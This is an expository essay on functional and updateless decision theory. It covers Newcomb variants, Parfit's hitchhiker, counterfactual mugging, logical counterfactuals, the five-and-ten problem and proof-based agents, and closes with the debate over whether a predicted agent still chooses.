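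CDT recommends taking both boxes, as it does in the ordinary problem, because the agent's act can't change what they hold. Here EDT agrees. In the ordinary problem, an EDT agent takes only one box because doing so is evidence that the box is full. In this version she has already seen that it is full, so her credence that it is full is 1 whichever act she supposes. Taking only that box gives her no further evidence that it is full and costs her $1,000. One-boxing and full boxes are still correlated across the population of players, but the correlation can't affect her decision because she has already conditioned on the box being full.

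So agents who would take both boxes usually see that one is empty. With q equal to 1, they can expect $11,000. Most philosophers accept this and still think these agents choose correctly. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that taking both boxes is rational because it is guaranteed to bring $1,000 more, even though almost everyone who irrationally takes one box ends up with a million.

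MacDermott and colleagues point out that a CDT or an EDT agent who heard about the game in advance would sign a contract to take one box on seeing the million, because signing would raise her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. An updateless agent has the same expected winnings without a contract. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it must also be rational to act as though one had. A causal theorist can agree that signing is rational but reject the inference, because signing influences the prediction, while leaving the $1,000 happens after the prediction and, on her view, has no influence on it.

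### Parfit's hitchhiker

Many people who would take both boxes change their minds when the same problem is presented as a different story. In a case that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and hand it over. The driver can't enforce this there, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

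Once in the city, a CDT agent sees nothing to gain by paying. An EDT agent also refuses, because, given that she is already safe, learning that she was $1,000 poorer would be bad news. If either can foresee this, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will most likely leave her where she is. An updateless agent compares the two policies from the desert:

> pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
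>
> refuse on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

She pays, and the gap between the policies is $979,010, the same as for the boxes when q was 1. Subtracting $1,001,000 from every payoff in the transparent Newcomb problem turns it into the hitchhiker's problem. The ride corresponds to the full box, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind. If the driver abandons the hitchhiker, she has no decision to make, just as an agent with q equal to 1 automatically takes what is there when the million is missing.

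Yudkowsky and Soares suggest two reasons why people's intuitions differ between the cases. The desert makes the danger vivid, and refusing to pay means betraying someone who has just saved the agent's life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. But this sensitivity also weakens the hitchhiker case as support for one-boxing. Someone who says the agent should pay may be thinking of the promise, which would be a reason to pay even a driver who couldn't detect lies. Without that moral element, a two-boxer can say that a rational passenger keeps her money.

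### Counterfactual mugging

In both of these cases, the agent who gives up $1,000 also gets the million or the rescue. In March 2009, Vladimir Nesov devised a case, *Counterfactual Mugging*, in which the agent who pays doesn't get the benefit. A predictor called Omega, known to be completely honest, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. (This is the version Dai used; Nesov had heads and tails the other way round.) She learns all this after the toss, when Omega tells her that the coin has landed heads and asks for the money.

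Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

> 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = +$4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After heads, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth nothing. An updateless agent hands over the money, while CDT and EDT agents keep theirs. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls the classical theories dynamically inconsistent here, because their followers would agree to the deal if someone asked them beforehand and refuse when the time comes. Omega need not be infallible for the sum to favour paying. If it is equally accurate about payers and refusers, anything above 50.5% is enough.

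Nesov ruled out the easy ways to make the payment profitable. The agent hears of the game too late to commit herself in advance, and she will never meet Omega again, so she can't be paying to build a reputation. On one interpretation of quantum physics, every outcome of a chance event occurs in some branch of reality, so a payer might take comfort in another self who collects the $10,000. Nesov therefore stipulated that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches.

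A reader who commented on the post offered a more ordinary parallel. A company is selling the last two $100 tickets in a draw for $10,000. The agent is out, so her friend Bob buys one for her with his own money, and it loses. Although the ticket is now worthless, she probably feels she owes Bob $100, because it was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Other readers replied that she has a friendship with Bob to look after, and that his prize, unlike Omega's, did not depend on whether she would have repaid him for a losing ticket. Unlike Omega, Bob also spent $100 on her behalf.

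The case also removes a defence that one-boxers have elsewhere. One principle behind the argument for two-boxing, stated in Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, is that an agent should not choose an act if she knows that some identifiable alternative would leave her better off. A functional decision theorist can claim to respect this principle in Newcomb's problem, even with transparent boxes, because she thinks that the million would not have been there if she had been going to take both. She can't make a similar claim when Omega asks her to pay. If her algorithm had returned "refuse", the coin would still have landed heads and she would still have her $100. She pays because of what would have happened on tails, even though she knows the coin landed heads.

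### Updating and causation are separate questions

FDT departs from CDT in two ways whose effects are easy to confuse. It treats the agent's choice as making a difference to copies and predictors that share her decision function, and it doesn't condition on what she has observed. MacDermott and colleagues separate the two with mechanised causal graphs. These are causal diagrams in which every variable is paired with a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how it responds to its causes. The mechanism of an act is the agent's policy.

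One of their two distinctions concerns updating. A theory that updates evaluates acts and takes the observation as given, and an updateless theory evaluates policies and leaves the observation out. For the causal versions, the quantities are

> updating: E(V | do(Act), Obs)
>
> updateless: E(V | do(Policy))

Changing only one half of the first formula achieves little. If an agent compares policies after conditioning on seeing a full box, the box is full under every policy she considers, so taking both boxes still yields more money.

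The other distinction concerns how the agent supposes that she acts or follows a policy. An evidential theory conditions on it, as it would on any piece of news. A causal theory intervenes on it in a diagram of physical causes, and a functional theory intervenes in a diagram that also contains logical connections, such as the one between two runs of the same code. Combining the two distinctions gives six theories, which MacDermott and colleagues compare on three problems:

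| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updating FDT | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the column for transparent boxes, every updateless theory recommends taking one box and every updating theory recommends taking both. So FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 because it is updateless, not because of its unusual view of causation.

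Updateless CDT agrees with FDT on Newcomb's problem but not on the twin prisoner's dilemma. It recommends one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor formed its forecast by examining the agent, so the diagram has a physical arrow from her policy to the prediction. Intervening on the policy changes the prediction and therefore the contents of the box, without any need for a logical connection. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a single piece of source code compiles separately into the agent's policy and her twin's. The code is a common cause of both policies, but neither influences the other. Physically altering the agent's compiled policy would leave the twin's unchanged, so she gains $1,000 by defecting. An FDT agent instead supposes that the code compiles differently wherever it runs, which changes both prisoners' policies. Being updateless makes no difference here, since neither prisoner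 observes anything before choosing.

A traditional causal theorist will object that updateless CDT is no longer about what the agent can cause. By the time the agent stands in front of the boxes, the predictor has examined her policy, and nothing she does now can change what her policy was then. Intervening on the policy means evaluating an earlier choice that she may never have had the chance to make.

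MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to differ only in problems such as the smoking lesion, which many philosophers regard as badly defined. Updateless EDT needs only correlations between policies and outcomes, which one could in principle collect by watching similar agents, whereas nobody yet knows how to discover what would follow from a logical intervention. Dai meant his own theory to be evidential, but it appears to recommend smoking in the lesion case, so MacDermott and colleagues prefer to class it with FDT.

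### Acting for situations that are not actual

The main drawback of going updateless, as counterfactual mugging shows, is that the agent loses real money for the sake of a gain she knows she will never receive. One reader of Nesov's post imagined a version in which Omega would have explained how to build a friendly artificial intelligence if the coin had landed the other way, and now asks the agent to murder fifteen people. If the prize is large enough, the expected-value calculation favours murder. Some replied that anyone who seems to hear such an offer has more likely gone mad. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle what to do if the offer is genuine. Critics of FDT have since built a case with the same structure, in which the agent takes a box that she can see contains a bomb.

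Not updating also lets the prior affect decisions in a way it doesn't in the classical theories. Let h be the probability of heads in the agent's prior. The policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − h) × $10,000 − h × $100, which is positive only if h is below about 99%. Imagine two agents who have both just seen the coin land heads and now agree about every fact. If one started with h at 50% and the other at 99.5%, the first pays and the second refuses. An updating agent can forget her old probabilities once she has updated them, but an updateless agent has to keep hers permanently. Someone therefore has to specify which probabilities she keeps, which might be those she held this morning or those she held before she had learned anything.

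Another comment under Nesov's post shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is also a predictor called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. The agent has a box from which No-mega will emerge with probability p, and Omega otherwise. Before she opens it, paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%. If p is 40% and Omega emerges, the updateless agent refuses, although she can see No-mega isn't there.

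One answer is that for every No-mega there might be an opposite being that rewards payers, and that the two should roughly cancel, so that only Omega's offer affects the decision. But the decision then still depends on the prior, and this answer needs some reason to think the two beings equally likely. The problem is harder if Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of π, paying out if the digit is odd and asking for money if it is even. The digit could never have been different, so a prior of 50% for each result reflects only that the agent hasn't done the calculation yet. Dai counts extending updatelessness to facts of this kind among the unsolved problems.

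Defenders reply that refusing can also leave an agent worse off, as in a symmetrical version of the mugging. Omega now asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who pays on both results is certain to leave with $9,900, while one who cares nothing for the result that did not occur is certain to leave with nothing. But the example is less decisive than it looks, because an updating agent might also pay. She might notice that she would reason identically after heads and after tails, and so regard paying now as what earns her the $10,000. This reasoning is less secure if Omega asks for $100 on heads and $200 on tails, because the two decisions are then no longer quite the same.

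*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* keeps the recommendations but presents them as a way of cooperating with one's past self, and drops the claim that they follow from a theory of rational choice. This suits the hitchhiker, whose past self wanted the ride and agreed to pay for it. It suits counterfactual mugging less well, because the agent's past self had never heard of Omega, so she has to honour a commitment she never made but would have.

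Dai presents the defenders' case as a puzzle. After the toss, the agent knows more than she did before. If she cares only about the actual world, and is sure there is only one, it is strange that her earlier, less informed self should want to overrule her. His critics don't find this strange, because a person's incentives can change while their values stay the same. The hitchhiker in the desert gains if the driver expects payment, but at the cash machine the same hitchhiker gains by not paying.

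The formalism avoids this conflict by assuming a particular kind of preference. An agent following Dai's algorithm assigns value to whole lists of histories, with one history for each way the world might be, and she still cares about every history on the list after learning which one she is in. She is as sure as anyone that the coin landed heads, but she also cares about what happens on tails. For her, paying Omega is like moving $100 out of one account so that $10,000 arrives in another. If someone cares only about what happens to her in the actual world, this gives her no reason to pay.

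Most people seem to be at least partly like that, and Dai lists this among his reasons for doubting the theory. He no longer fully endorses UDT, though he still thinks it is better than any other specific proposal he knows of. He also notes that people can't read their own source code, so it is unclear how they could work out which other decisions are tied to theirs. And there is still no agreed way to fill in the "mathematical intuition" that he left for others to specify, which has to determine how the world would go if an algorithm returned an answer that it mathematically cannot return.

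## Can the theory say what would follow if the algorithm gave a different output?

Nobody can yet say in general what would follow if the algorithm gave a different output, and some critics think nobody ever will. To choose between one box and both, an FDT agent has to work out what would follow if her decision function returned "one box" and if it returned "both boxes". The function is deterministic, so it returns only one of these on any given input. Supposing that it returns the other is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 equals 3159. A statement about what would be true in such a case is called a logical counterfactual.

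Most counterfactuals are easier because they describe situations that didn't occur but contain no contradiction. On the usual philosophical account, "If the vase had stood nearer the edge, it would have fallen" is true if the vase falls in the possible worlds that are most like ours except that it stands nearer the edge. But 6288 and 1048 have the same sum in every possible world, and the usual account counts a conditional as true whenever its "if" clause is true in no possible world. "If my function returned 'both boxes', I would get $1,000" and "If my function returned 'both boxes', I would get $1,001,000" would then both be true, so an agent couldn't use them to choose. This is why Soares and Levinstein say that a full specification of FDT needs nontrivial logical counterfactuals, meaning ones that are not all automatically true.

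Switching to evidential reasoning doesn't remove the difficulty. An agent's credence in an outcome given an act is her credence in both together, divided by her credence in the act. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent with a sufficiently accurate model of a deterministic world gives zero credence to every act she won't perform, so her credence in any outcome given such an act is undefined.

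### Technical or philosophical?

Pearl explained how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has done the same for the other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and they aren't sure that Pearl's framework can be extended to solve it.

To avoid the contradiction in supposing that her function has a different output, the agent could suppose instead that she has a different function, which is no more contradictory than supposing that she has a different car. However, the predictor examined the function she actually has. If she imagines replacing only the function in her own head, the prediction stays the same and she gets the causal theorist's answer. To get the functional theorist's answer, she must also imagine that everyone who predicted her old function did so as if it behaved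 like the new one, which brings back the original problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares still call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", because people already reason this way. Mathematicians work out what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its falsity may well be a contradiction. People also think about how their choices bear on what others expect of them. An FDT agent needs a theory only of how a predictor's forecast would differ if her own output were different, not of every impossible supposition.

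The comparison with mathematicians supports less than it seems to, because an FDT agent has to keep reasoning about an output even when she can see that her function won't return it. Someone exploring an unproved conjecture can reason about both the conjecture and its negation only until she learns which one leads to a contradiction.

The website essay *Contaminated Worlds Theory* argues that logicians can write rules for reasoning about impossible worlds without much trouble, but that FDT doesn't specify what else changes in such a world. If 6288 + 1048 were 3159, would 6289 + 1048 be 3160? Would 1048 + 6288 change too? Logic alone doesn't favour an answer, and an FDT agent needs the corresponding answer for every process that resembles her own. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* lists this gap as one of the theory's challenges, alongside its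 counterintuitive recommendations.

### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that does without a graph. As in Dai's original post, the world is a program, E(), which may run the agent's program, A(), both in the agent's body and inside the predictor. E() computes an outcome, and A() returns a policy. The agent looks for proofs of sentences of the form

> A() = π → E() = o

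which means "if the agent returns policy π, the outcome is o". The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to express facts about what programs do. The procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Take the best outcome, and check for each policy in turn whether PA proves that returning it leads to that outcome.
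3. Return the first policy that has such a proof. If none does, go on to the next outcome.
4. If the outcomes run out, return the first policy on the list.

Suppose that a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts the choice by running A(). The best outcome is $1,001,000, but E() fills the box only if the predictor's run returns "one box", and the body's run always gives the same answer. The agent finds no proof that either policy yields $1,001,000. It does find a short proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If A() returns "one box", the predictor's run does too, so the box is full and the body takes only that box. The agent therefore returns "one box". The agent's copies are located as part of finding the proof, so nobody has to mark them on a diagram.

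The procedure needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop, because otherwise the agent could never be sure that no proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not to build a working agent. More seriously, there may be no proof to find if the outcome depends on chance, or if other agents are searching for proofs about this one.

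### The five-and-ten problem

The procedure also relies on the logician's arrow, which is weaker than the English "if". In ordinary logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. It is therefore true whenever P is false, whatever Q is, and an agent that relies on such sentences can conclude that it should refuse free money.

A $5 note and a $10 note lie on a table, and a program may take one. It searches, up to some generous length, for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is more than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This looks foolproof, but consider the sentence S:

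> If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing.

The program can prove S with the help of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. According to Löb's theorem, if PA proves "if S is provable, then S is true", then PA proves S itself. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that S has a proof within the program's reach.
2. The program finds it, compares $5 with nothing, and takes the $5.
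3. Because it takes the $5, it gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. Because it doesn't take the $10, the second half of S has a false "if" clause and is true as well.
5. So if S is provable, S is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, since it can follow what the program does.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
7. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

(A version of the theorem covers searches of limited length, if the limit is high enough.) The program has made no logical mistake. S is true, and the program does get $5. But the second half of S is true only because the program doesn't take the $10, and it doesn't take the $10 because it has proved S. Logicians and decision theorists call this a spurious proof, because it establishes a conditional without showing what the $10 note is worth.

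The standard fix is the chicken rule. Before it compares payoffs, the agent searches for a proof that it won't take the $5 and for a proof that it won't take the $10. If it finds one, it immediately takes the note it has just proved it won't take. Suppose PA proved "if I take the $10, I get nothing". PA also proves "if I take the $10, I get $10", because those are the rules of the game. Together these imply that the agent won't take the $10. The agent would find that proof and take the $10, so PA would have proved something false. If PA proves only truths, it therefore can't prove that taking the $10 yields nothing, and the agent is left with the sensible conditionals and takes the $10.

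Soares and Fallenstein's procedure has a similar safeguard when it evaluates its own options. If PA proved that the procedure would not return some policy, PA would also prove that returning that policy leads to the best outcome, because anything follows from a falsehood. The procedure would then return the policy, contradicting the proof. They credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with showing that the procedure therefore picks the best policy for which PA can prove an outcome.

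This protection has drawbacks. The agent must be unable to prove what it will do before it does it, however powerful its reasoning is otherwise. It must also be set up to take any action it proves it won't take, so if an error in its axioms let it prove that it would never jump off a bridge, it would jump. On a real computer, which has no oracle, the rule removes only the spurious proofs the agent has had time to look for.

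The safeguard also fails when the agent evaluates some other program. Soares and Fallenstein imagine one that always returns "Low", where "High" yields 3, "Med" yields 2 and "Low" yields 1. PA proves that this program doesn't return "Med", so it also proves that returning "Med" would yield 3, and the procedure may name "Med" as the program's best option. Soares and Fallenstein answer the objection that a program with a fixed answer has no options by asking how complicated a program has to be to count as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count.

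### When the agent can compute the prediction

The chicken rule stops an agent from proving what it will do, but the agent can still work out what someone else has predicted, and in Newcomb's problem this can cost it almost a million dollars. In the "agent simulates predictor" case, the predictor is a program that reasons about the agent's source code. The agent has the predictor's code and far more computing power, so it can run the predictor and see the forecast.

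If the forecast is "one box", the agent knows that the opaque box is full. It can prove that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000, so it takes both. If the forecast is "both boxes", the opaque box is empty, and the agent again takes both, since that yields $1,000 instead of nothing. The predictor can't run the agent in full, but it can work through this short argument, so it predicts that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty. A slower agent that couldn't run the predictor, but could prove that the forecast would match its choice, would take one box and get $1,000,000.

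A one-boxer might object that the powerful agent has misunderstood its own calculation. If the predictor's forecasts are correct, the agent can't take two boxes after a forecast of "one box", so it shouldn't count on $1,001,000. The objection is reasonable, but ordinary logic doesn't rule out the $1,001,000. Once the agent has computed the forecast "one box" and accepts that the forecast must match its choice, supposing that it takes both boxes contradicts what it knows. From that contradiction it can prove that taking both yields $1,001,000 and also that it yields $1,000. To consider taking both, the agent has to give up either the forecast or the link between forecast and choice, and a theory of logical counterfactuals would have to specify which.

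Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which predictive power is harmful in much the same way. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human knows this and writes 9, trusting the agent to foresee it. The agent does, and writes 1, since it would get nothing with any higher number. The human gets $9 and the agent gets $1 because the agent can predict the human's choice.

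An updateless agent might treat the result of a calculation as it treats an observation. It would settle on a policy before running the predictor, such as "take one box whatever the simulation shows", and the predictor could then see that it would keep to that policy. But the agent has to calculate something to compare policies. If it sets aside too few results, it knows the forecast and takes both boxes. If it sets aside too many, it may not understand the game well enough to find a good policy. The same difficulty arises when Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin. Nobody has a general rule for where the agent should stop.

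### Do logical counterfactuals exist?

In an October post, *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2026) argues that even a cleverer procedure would fail to find the logical counterfactuals about computations that FDT needs, because they don't exist. She concludes that FDT is ill-defined and that no one can adequately formalize it.

She objects mainly to supposing that a particular program, on a particular input, returns one value when it in fact returns another. She assumes a consistent mathematical theory, such as PA, in which one can prove what answer a halting program gives by tracing its steps. Adding the assumption that the program gives a different answer therefore produces a contradiction, from which everything follows. One can suppose that the vase was in a different position without changing the laws of logic, but there is no consistent description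 of the program returning a different value, so it is unclear what would make one claim about that situation better than another.

The title alludes to a fable in which mice agree that a bell around the cat's neck would keep them safe, then discover that none of them can put it there. Similarly, FDT's formula gives definite advice when it is given a graph of what depends on the agent's output, but nobody knows how to supply that graph. Much of the case for FDT rests on how good the advice is. Yudkowsky and Soares describe supplying the graph as unfinished work, whereas jessicata thinks the task has no well-defined solution. She also defends a weaker claim, that the problem is difficult, impossible or ill-posed, and says that it is a philosophical problem in any case.

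One defence is that the agent doesn't need a fact about an impossible world, because she doesn't yet know which output is impossible. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How counterfactual are logical counterfactuals* holds that logical counterfactuals make sense only for reasoners with limited resources, who cannot work out an answer that is already logically determined. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* develops a related idea, in which the agent deliberately sets aside some of what she knows until more than one choice is consistent with the rest.

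*How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, November 2026) uses a parable that shows why this is attractive. A customer in the asteroid belt sues a robot for delivering a pizza by a slow route. The customer simulates the pizza's flight along both routes and finds that the short one takes 15 minutes and the long one an hour. The robot replies that an accurate simulation would have to include the whole space station, with the robot and its programming, and that no accurate simulation could show it choosing the short route. The judge accepts the customer's simulation. Other robots have tried to plan their deliveries with the full simulation, but they see only a simulated robot starting up a simulation, and so on until the computer runs out of memory.

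So the useful model for choosing a route leaves out how the robot decides. This works because the pizza's flight depends only on the speed and direction of the launch, not on the robot's reasoning. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box depend on a forecast of the agent's reasoning. If she leaves that reasoning out of her model but holds the forecast fixed, she gets the causal theorist's simulation, in which taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. If she also drops the forecast and keeps only the rule that it matches her output, she gets the functional theorist's simulation. Limited knowledge allows her to consider an alternative, but it doesn't determine which facts to carry over into it, and the defence doesn't answer this part of jessicata's objection.

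Another response is to settle for a less general theory. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* openly ignores logical counterfactuals and offers no abstract definition of when two algorithms are the same. It also argues that decision theory starts to turn into game theory once predictors forecast what an agent would do in situations that may never arise, as in the familiar example of refusing a blackmailer. This approach might be enough when the agent faces a twin or a predictor whose workings it understands, but it gives up on a formula that applies to any world the agent might be in.

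If jessicata is right, one-boxers lose one argument for their choice but still have others. She objects to the published FDT formula and explicitly exempts timeless decision theory, UDT and a version of EDT that conditions on logical facts. Updateless EDT also recommends taking one box, without intervening on a function, though it must still avoid dividing by zero when an agent becomes certain of her own policy.

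### Proving what one should do

Two other posts from late 2026 discuss the search for an agent that doesn't have to suppose anything false. They start from a set of programs that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) entered in a tournament. The programs play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which also traps the program in the five-and-ten problem. If PA proved that both cooperate, each would find the proof and cooperate, so by the theorem PA does prove it.

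In *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search*, transhumanist_atom_understander objects to the word "otherwise" because a program can't tell that no proof exists, so in practice it has to give up at some arbitrary proof length. The author proposes searching for proofs of "I should cooperate" and "I should defect" at the same time and acting on whichever is found first, but reports that the first attempt was a dead end. The program cooperates with itself, but it would defect only if it found a proof of its own cooperation, which can't happen unless PA is inconsistent. It runs forever against an opponent that always defects.

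Five days later, in *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (2026), transhumanist_atom_understander presented a program that could reach either answer. For this program, "I should cooperate" means that there is a proof that the opponent cooperates. "I should defect" means that a proof of the opponent's defection comes before any proof of its own defection. The program defects against an opponent that always defects, and it cooperates with a copy of itself. It also cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, so it misses a chance to exploit that opponent.

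The author found these conditions by trying combinations automatically, and offers no rationale for them beyond a guess that they make sense. This is a weakness if the aim is a theory of choice. The program never works out what would happen if it acted otherwise, because someone has already specified what counts as a reason for each act. In proof-based UDT, the agent was supposed to derive those reasons from a description of the world and a ranking of outcomes. The posts also cover only the prisoner's dilemma and don't explain what "I should take one box" would mean.

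### Telling the agent how the prediction works

One can also build an agent that takes one box without solving any of this. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested such an agent in a small simulation of Newcomb's problem. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents with an incomplete model of the world. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses without probabilities. When it does, it scores each policy by its expected value under the worst of those hypotheses and picks the highest-scoring one.

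In the experiment the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing. A policy is a probability p of taking one box. The predictor reads the policy and has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1, and it forecasts one-boxing with probability

> m = p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α).

At α = 1 this equals p, and at α = 0.5 it is one half whatever the policy is. The agent gets $10 whenever the opaque box is full and an extra $1 whenever it takes both, so the expected reward is 10m + (1 − p). Always taking one box is worth 10α and always taking both is worth 11 − 10α, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing is worth $10 and two-boxing $1. Averaging over 1,000 episodes, Aryal and colleagues found that their agent consistently picked the better policy on each side of the threshold.

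They conclude that the agent takes one box for the correct reason, whereas an EDT agent does so without modelling the causal structure accurately. The result is less impressive than this suggests, because the agent starts out knowing every payoff and the predictor's accuracy, and has nothing to learn. With no uncertainty about the rules, considering the worst case makes no difference, and the agent simply calculates the expected value of each policy. It takes one box because of the formula for m, which the experimenters wrote into its model of the world.

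The agent does avoid logical counterfactuals, because it never supposes that a fixed program has a different output. It has a list of policies and a rule for what the predictor does with each. An FDT agent would have no difficulty either if someone gave her a correct graph. The dependence in the experiment is also ordinary causal dependence, because in every round the agent selects a policy and then passes it to the simulated environment, where the predictor reads it. A causal decision theorist who could choose a policy before the predictor read it would also choose to take one box. But in Newcomb's problem, the predictor has finished reading before the agent begins to choose.

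## If the prediction is already made, is there anything left to choose?

After the predictor has left, the agent still has to work out what to do and then do it, so in that sense it still has a choice. But if choosing requires being able to act independently of the prediction, a reliable predictor rules that out. People who agree about everything that happens in the game can still disagree about which of these counts as choosing, and about whether choosing in that sense gives the agent a reason to leave the $1,000.

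### The argument that the agent is only read

In 1977 the philosopher J. L. Mackie analyzed Newcomb's problem by asking how the predictor could be right. Kris Yotam's wiki has diagrams in the style of Mackie's paper, which mark the choice as closed to deliberation if the player's character has already fixed it. Mackie thought it idle to ask what such a player should do. *Against Newcomb* (2025) quotes his verdict that the situation "simply cannot occur". It also reports José Luis Bermúdez's argument that the player has no decision to make in the philosopher Arif Ahmed's version of the problem.

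People who discuss the problem online often make a broader version of the argument. They think asking what a reliably predicted person should choose is as pointless as asking what a circuit should output once someone has wired it. Suppose an algorithm watches people for years and then sorts them into groups made up entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors. Each group plays a game. If everyone in the group cooperates, they get $100 each. If only some cooperate, the defectors get $200 each and the cooperators get nothing. If everyone defects, nobody gets anything. A free person could behave like a cooperator for years and then defect at the last minute. If the algorithm is so good that nobody ever gets away with this, the argument goes, then people can't change what they are in the moment, so they aren't choosing.

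The argument implies that if the agent is free, she should take both boxes, because her choice can differ from what the predictor expected. If she isn't free, what she thinks makes no difference, and she can only hope that she turns out to be a one-boxer. An agent who doesn't know whether she is free should therefore take both boxes.

But what an unfree agent thinks may well make a difference. Ancient critics of the Stoic doctrine of fate made a similar "idle argument", in which a sick man needn't call a doctor because he is fated either to recover or not. The Stoics answered that he might be fated to recover by calling the doctor. Similarly, an agent might be bound to take one box because she is bound to think the problem through and conclude that she should.

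Those who hold that prediction excludes choice usually add that the agent should commit herself to one box beforehand, if she can. Schwarz thinks this advice is uncontroversial, but points out that a person who binds herself turns her future self into an automaton that carries out a plan without deciding anything. So there are two questions, what to choose now and what kind of agent to be. *Does dissolving Newcomb's paradox matter?* accepts that the paradox can be dissolved, but doubts that this achieves much philosophically. Separating the two questions still leaves open which one a theory of rational choice should answer.

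### Is better-than-chance prediction enough?

The argument needs a premise about how much predictability takes away a person's freedom. Its defenders say that someone doesn't choose an act freely if a predictor can forecast it better than chance, no matter how hard she tries to prevent this. Suppose she will lose $100,000 if someone can forecast which side of the bed she will get out of, every day for a month, with more than 75% accuracy. If she loses, they conclude that she wasn't freely choosing the side. Forecasting only that she will get out of bed tomorrow wouldn't show that she lacks freedom, because she has no wish to make that forecast wrong.

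Another explanation is that she is bad at being unpredictable. She could win the bet by tossing a coin each morning, and she would then count as free by this test. But she would have less say over which side she takes than if she chose it herself, however predictably.

The clause about trying to prevent the forecast also makes it unclear whether the premise applies to a one-boxer, since she wants the predictor to forecast her choice correctly. Only someone who hopes to take both boxes and find the million inside needs the predictor to fail. But without the clause, the premise would imply that nobody freely takes $100 over $1, since almost anyone could forecast that choice.

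A predictor's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how well it predicts any one player. A predictor might be able to read only 2% of people, be right about them 90% of the time, and guess at random about everyone else. Its overall accuracy would be 50.8%. That is enough for EDT to recommend one box to a player who can't tell whether she is in the 2%, although for the other 98% the prediction is no better than a coin toss.

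If the predictor is far more accurate than this, its accuracy still needs explaining. In a scene from *The philosopher's paradox*, by Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. Her answer may be all it needs, because her classmates scoff at anyone who passes up the $1,000. Viger, Hoefer and Viger argue that people make rational decisions against a background of attitudes that are coherent over time. If they are right, a choice that is predictable because it follows from someone's settled attitudes is a normal case of rational choice.

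### The algorithm still has to run

Defenders of logical decision theories tend to answer as compatibilists, who hold that people can make real choices in a world where everything follows from what came before. On this view, a person chooses when she considers her options and acts on the result, even if someone predicted what she would do. If engineers copied her mind onto a computer, the copy would reason about the boxes step by step, as she does. It would be odd to say that the copy wasn't deciding merely because its program was deterministic.

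Compatibilists point out that a correct forecast of one-boxing doesn't make the agent take one box, just as a correct forecast of rain doesn't make it rain. The predictor has to work out what her reasoning will lead her to choose, and its forecast is correct only if it matches that choice. Her genes and upbringing shaped how she reasons, but they affect this choice only through her reasoning. As Soares and Levinstein put it, an agent is still free to choose any of the available acts even if someone has predicted her choice.

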